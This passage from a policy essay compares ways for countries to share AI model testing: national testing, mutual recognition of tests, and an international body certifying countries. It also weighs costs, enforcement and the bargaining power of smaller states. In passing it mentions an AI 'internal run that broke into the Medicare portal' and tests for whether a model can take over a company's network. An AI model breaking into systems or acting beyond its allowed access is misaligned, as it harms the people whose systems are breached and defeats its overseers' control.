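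Money and staff are also short. Twenty offices the size of AISI would cost about £1.3 billion a year and need more than 2,000 technical staff, far more than the field has. The price is rising. In October the British government announced another £120 million for AISI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

Most countries don't need sensitive access for the checks that matter most to them. Australia could test the Melbourne triage assistant through the hospital's ordinary login, and Kenya could test a Kiswahili chatbot the same way. Perhaps five offices could then test for dangerous abilities on everyone's behalf, if the other fifteen countries were willing to rely on them.

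### Accepting another country's tests

Under mutual recognition, one country accepts another's tests or approvals in place of its own. A country gives up much less control by accepting tests than by accepting approvals. If Britain's AISI reports that a model can take over a company's network, Australia can use the finding and still decide for itself whether to allow the model. But if Australia has agreed to accept British approvals, it has to allow any model Britain approves. Governments that worry about sovereignty should find it much easier to sign an agreement that covers only tests.

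If members agree that any one member's approval opens every market, a developer will take its model to the most lenient office. Members could prevent this by assigning each model to an office at random, much as the Gujarat experiment assigned auditors. Even then, an office might be too lenient. AISI, for example, needs American developers to keep sharing their models, which gives it a reason to go easy on them. A second office could repeat a sample of AISI's tests, and if AISI turned out to be too lenient, the other members could stop accepting its results and run their own tests. That would be slow and expensive for a country that had closed its testing office.

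The United States would fit awkwardly into such an agreement because its main benchmark is classified and its civilian testing office has stopped publishing regular assessments, which would leave foreign governments little to recognise. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a November 2026 report from the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, calls for countries to coordinate their evaluations so that the evidence is comparable and others can review it. Its contributors include Huawei, Alibaba and European academics. A Chinese-led body has an obvious interest in seeing more of what American testers know, but mutual recognition can't work without some evidence that other countries can inspect.

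The same report assessed 24 countries and found that most were better at setting up institutions than at technical evaluation and verification. Mutual recognition would therefore mostly mean many countries accepting test results from a few. Kenya, for example, would accept Singapore's scoring of Kiswahili, but Singapore would have little Kenyan work to accept unless Kenya got the means to run its own tests.

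### Certifying countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a third arrangement, in which an international organisation judges governments and leaves the companies to them. They borrow from the bodies that set standards for aviation, shipping and the fight against money laundering. It would work like this:

1. States agree on minimum safety standards for civilian AI and set up an International AI Organization.
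2. Each state regulates its own developers.
3. The organisation checks whether a state's rules and enforcement meet the standards, and certifies the state if they do.
4. Certified states ban imports of goods whose supply chains contain AI from uncertified ones. They can also stop exporting AI chips to them.
5. To keep its certificate, a state may have to write these bans into its own law.

Punishing a rule-breaker is expensive, so each country hopes the others will do it. The proposal's optional fifth step addresses this old problem by taking away the certificate of any country that fails to punish a violation. Members could then avoid enforcing the rules only by acting together.

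The proposal would also spare companies from opening their laboratories to inspectors from rival states, because national regulators would deal with the developers. A poorer country could ask the organisation to monitor firms on its behalf. Certification could also cover harm that happens before a product goes on sale, which checks at market entry usually miss. Before certifying the United States, for example, the organisation could ask whether any American regulator had the power to inspect the sort of internal run that broke into the Medicare portal.

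The threat would be hard to carry out if the United States refused to take part. The Melbourne hospital couldn't buy its triage assistant, because the assistant runs on an American model. The ban would also affect many other goods and services, since American companies now use AI to write software, design products and run offices. Australia would have to give up a large part of its trade with the United States, or trace which goods were made with AI at any stage. Open-weight models would also be hard to trace, because a firm can retrain one and rename it. The threat would therefore work best on small countries, and the countries that train the most dangerous models could more easily ignore it.

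Trager and colleagues say their scheme depends on enough international agreement about minimum standards, and suggest a small group of states could start without the rest. Even that group would struggle to set the first standard. If the standard required a law making developers evaluate their models, only the EU would qualify among the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied. A weaker standard would let more countries in but guarantee less. Trager and colleagues also want both frontier and non-frontier states on the organisation's board. Such broad representation can't be taken for granted, because no African country helped negotiate the Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI.

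The three arrangements differ most clearly when they come under strain:

| | Every country tests | Countries recognise each other's tests | A body certifies countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can veto a model | Each country, for its own market | Each country, unless it has agreed to accept others' approvals | National regulators; the body can also shut out a whole country |
| Who bears the cost | Every government, and developers that must go through each review | Mainly the countries with testing offices, unless the others contribute | Members jointly, plus each country's own regulator |
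| If one side defects | Other countries can close their markets but can't stop leaks or attacks from abroad | Others stop accepting its results and have to test again | Members cut trade with it and lose some of that trade themselves |

A workable system would probably combine the first two. Countries would accept each other's evidence on dangerous abilities, but each would run its own local tests and make its own decision. Certification could come later, if the largest AI powers ever wanted it.

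### What smaller countries can bargain with

A small country has little power to make a developer do anything expensive. If meeting Australia's rules costs a developer $30 million a year and it earns $20 million a year there, it will leave. If ten countries of that size adopt the same rules and accept a single evaluation between them, leaving would lose the developer $200 million a year and complying would still cost $30 million, so it will probably stay. If the ten adopt different rules that each cost $30 million to meet, it will leave all of them.

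The group could also survive some defections, since the developer would still have $100 million at stake with five members left. But members would be tempted to leave, because a country outside the group would get the same safer model without a dispute with the US government. If enough countries reasoned that way, none would be left to enforce the rules.

Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues review, thinks such efforts are misdirected. He argues that the EU's AI Act has faltered, that international agreements can't bind the United States, and that countries without a frontier developer should concentrate on how people use AI. The Commission's requests for information count somewhat against the first claim, but it hasn't yet fined or restricted any of the recipients, so Leicht may still be right that enforcement is politically fragile. Schwab and colleagues agree that these countries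 can't by themselves write treaties that bind the leading laboratories, but think they can develop the shared evaluations, incident reports and other practical tools that such treaties would need.

Chatham House thinks even minimal global governance has no chance without the United States and its companies. In another study, cited by Schwab and colleagues, it argues that real coordination will be possible only after an AI crisis that crosses borders. The Medicare break-in crossed a border but did limited damage, and Australia responded with a national plan. Unless a crisis comes first, Burnham's G20 agreement would have to succeed without the one Chatham House thinks is necessary.

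Britain regained its access without threatening to close its market. AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, so developers have good reason to want that work to continue. A country with a scarce skill can offer it in exchange for access. Kenya has one too, because Singapore can't easily find people who know how fraudsters write in Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant in a joint exercise get direct access to the models, lead at least one part and have the right to publish. Kenya could ask for those terms before it writes another ten tasks, and with open-weight models, the network could grant them without permission from any developer or the US government.
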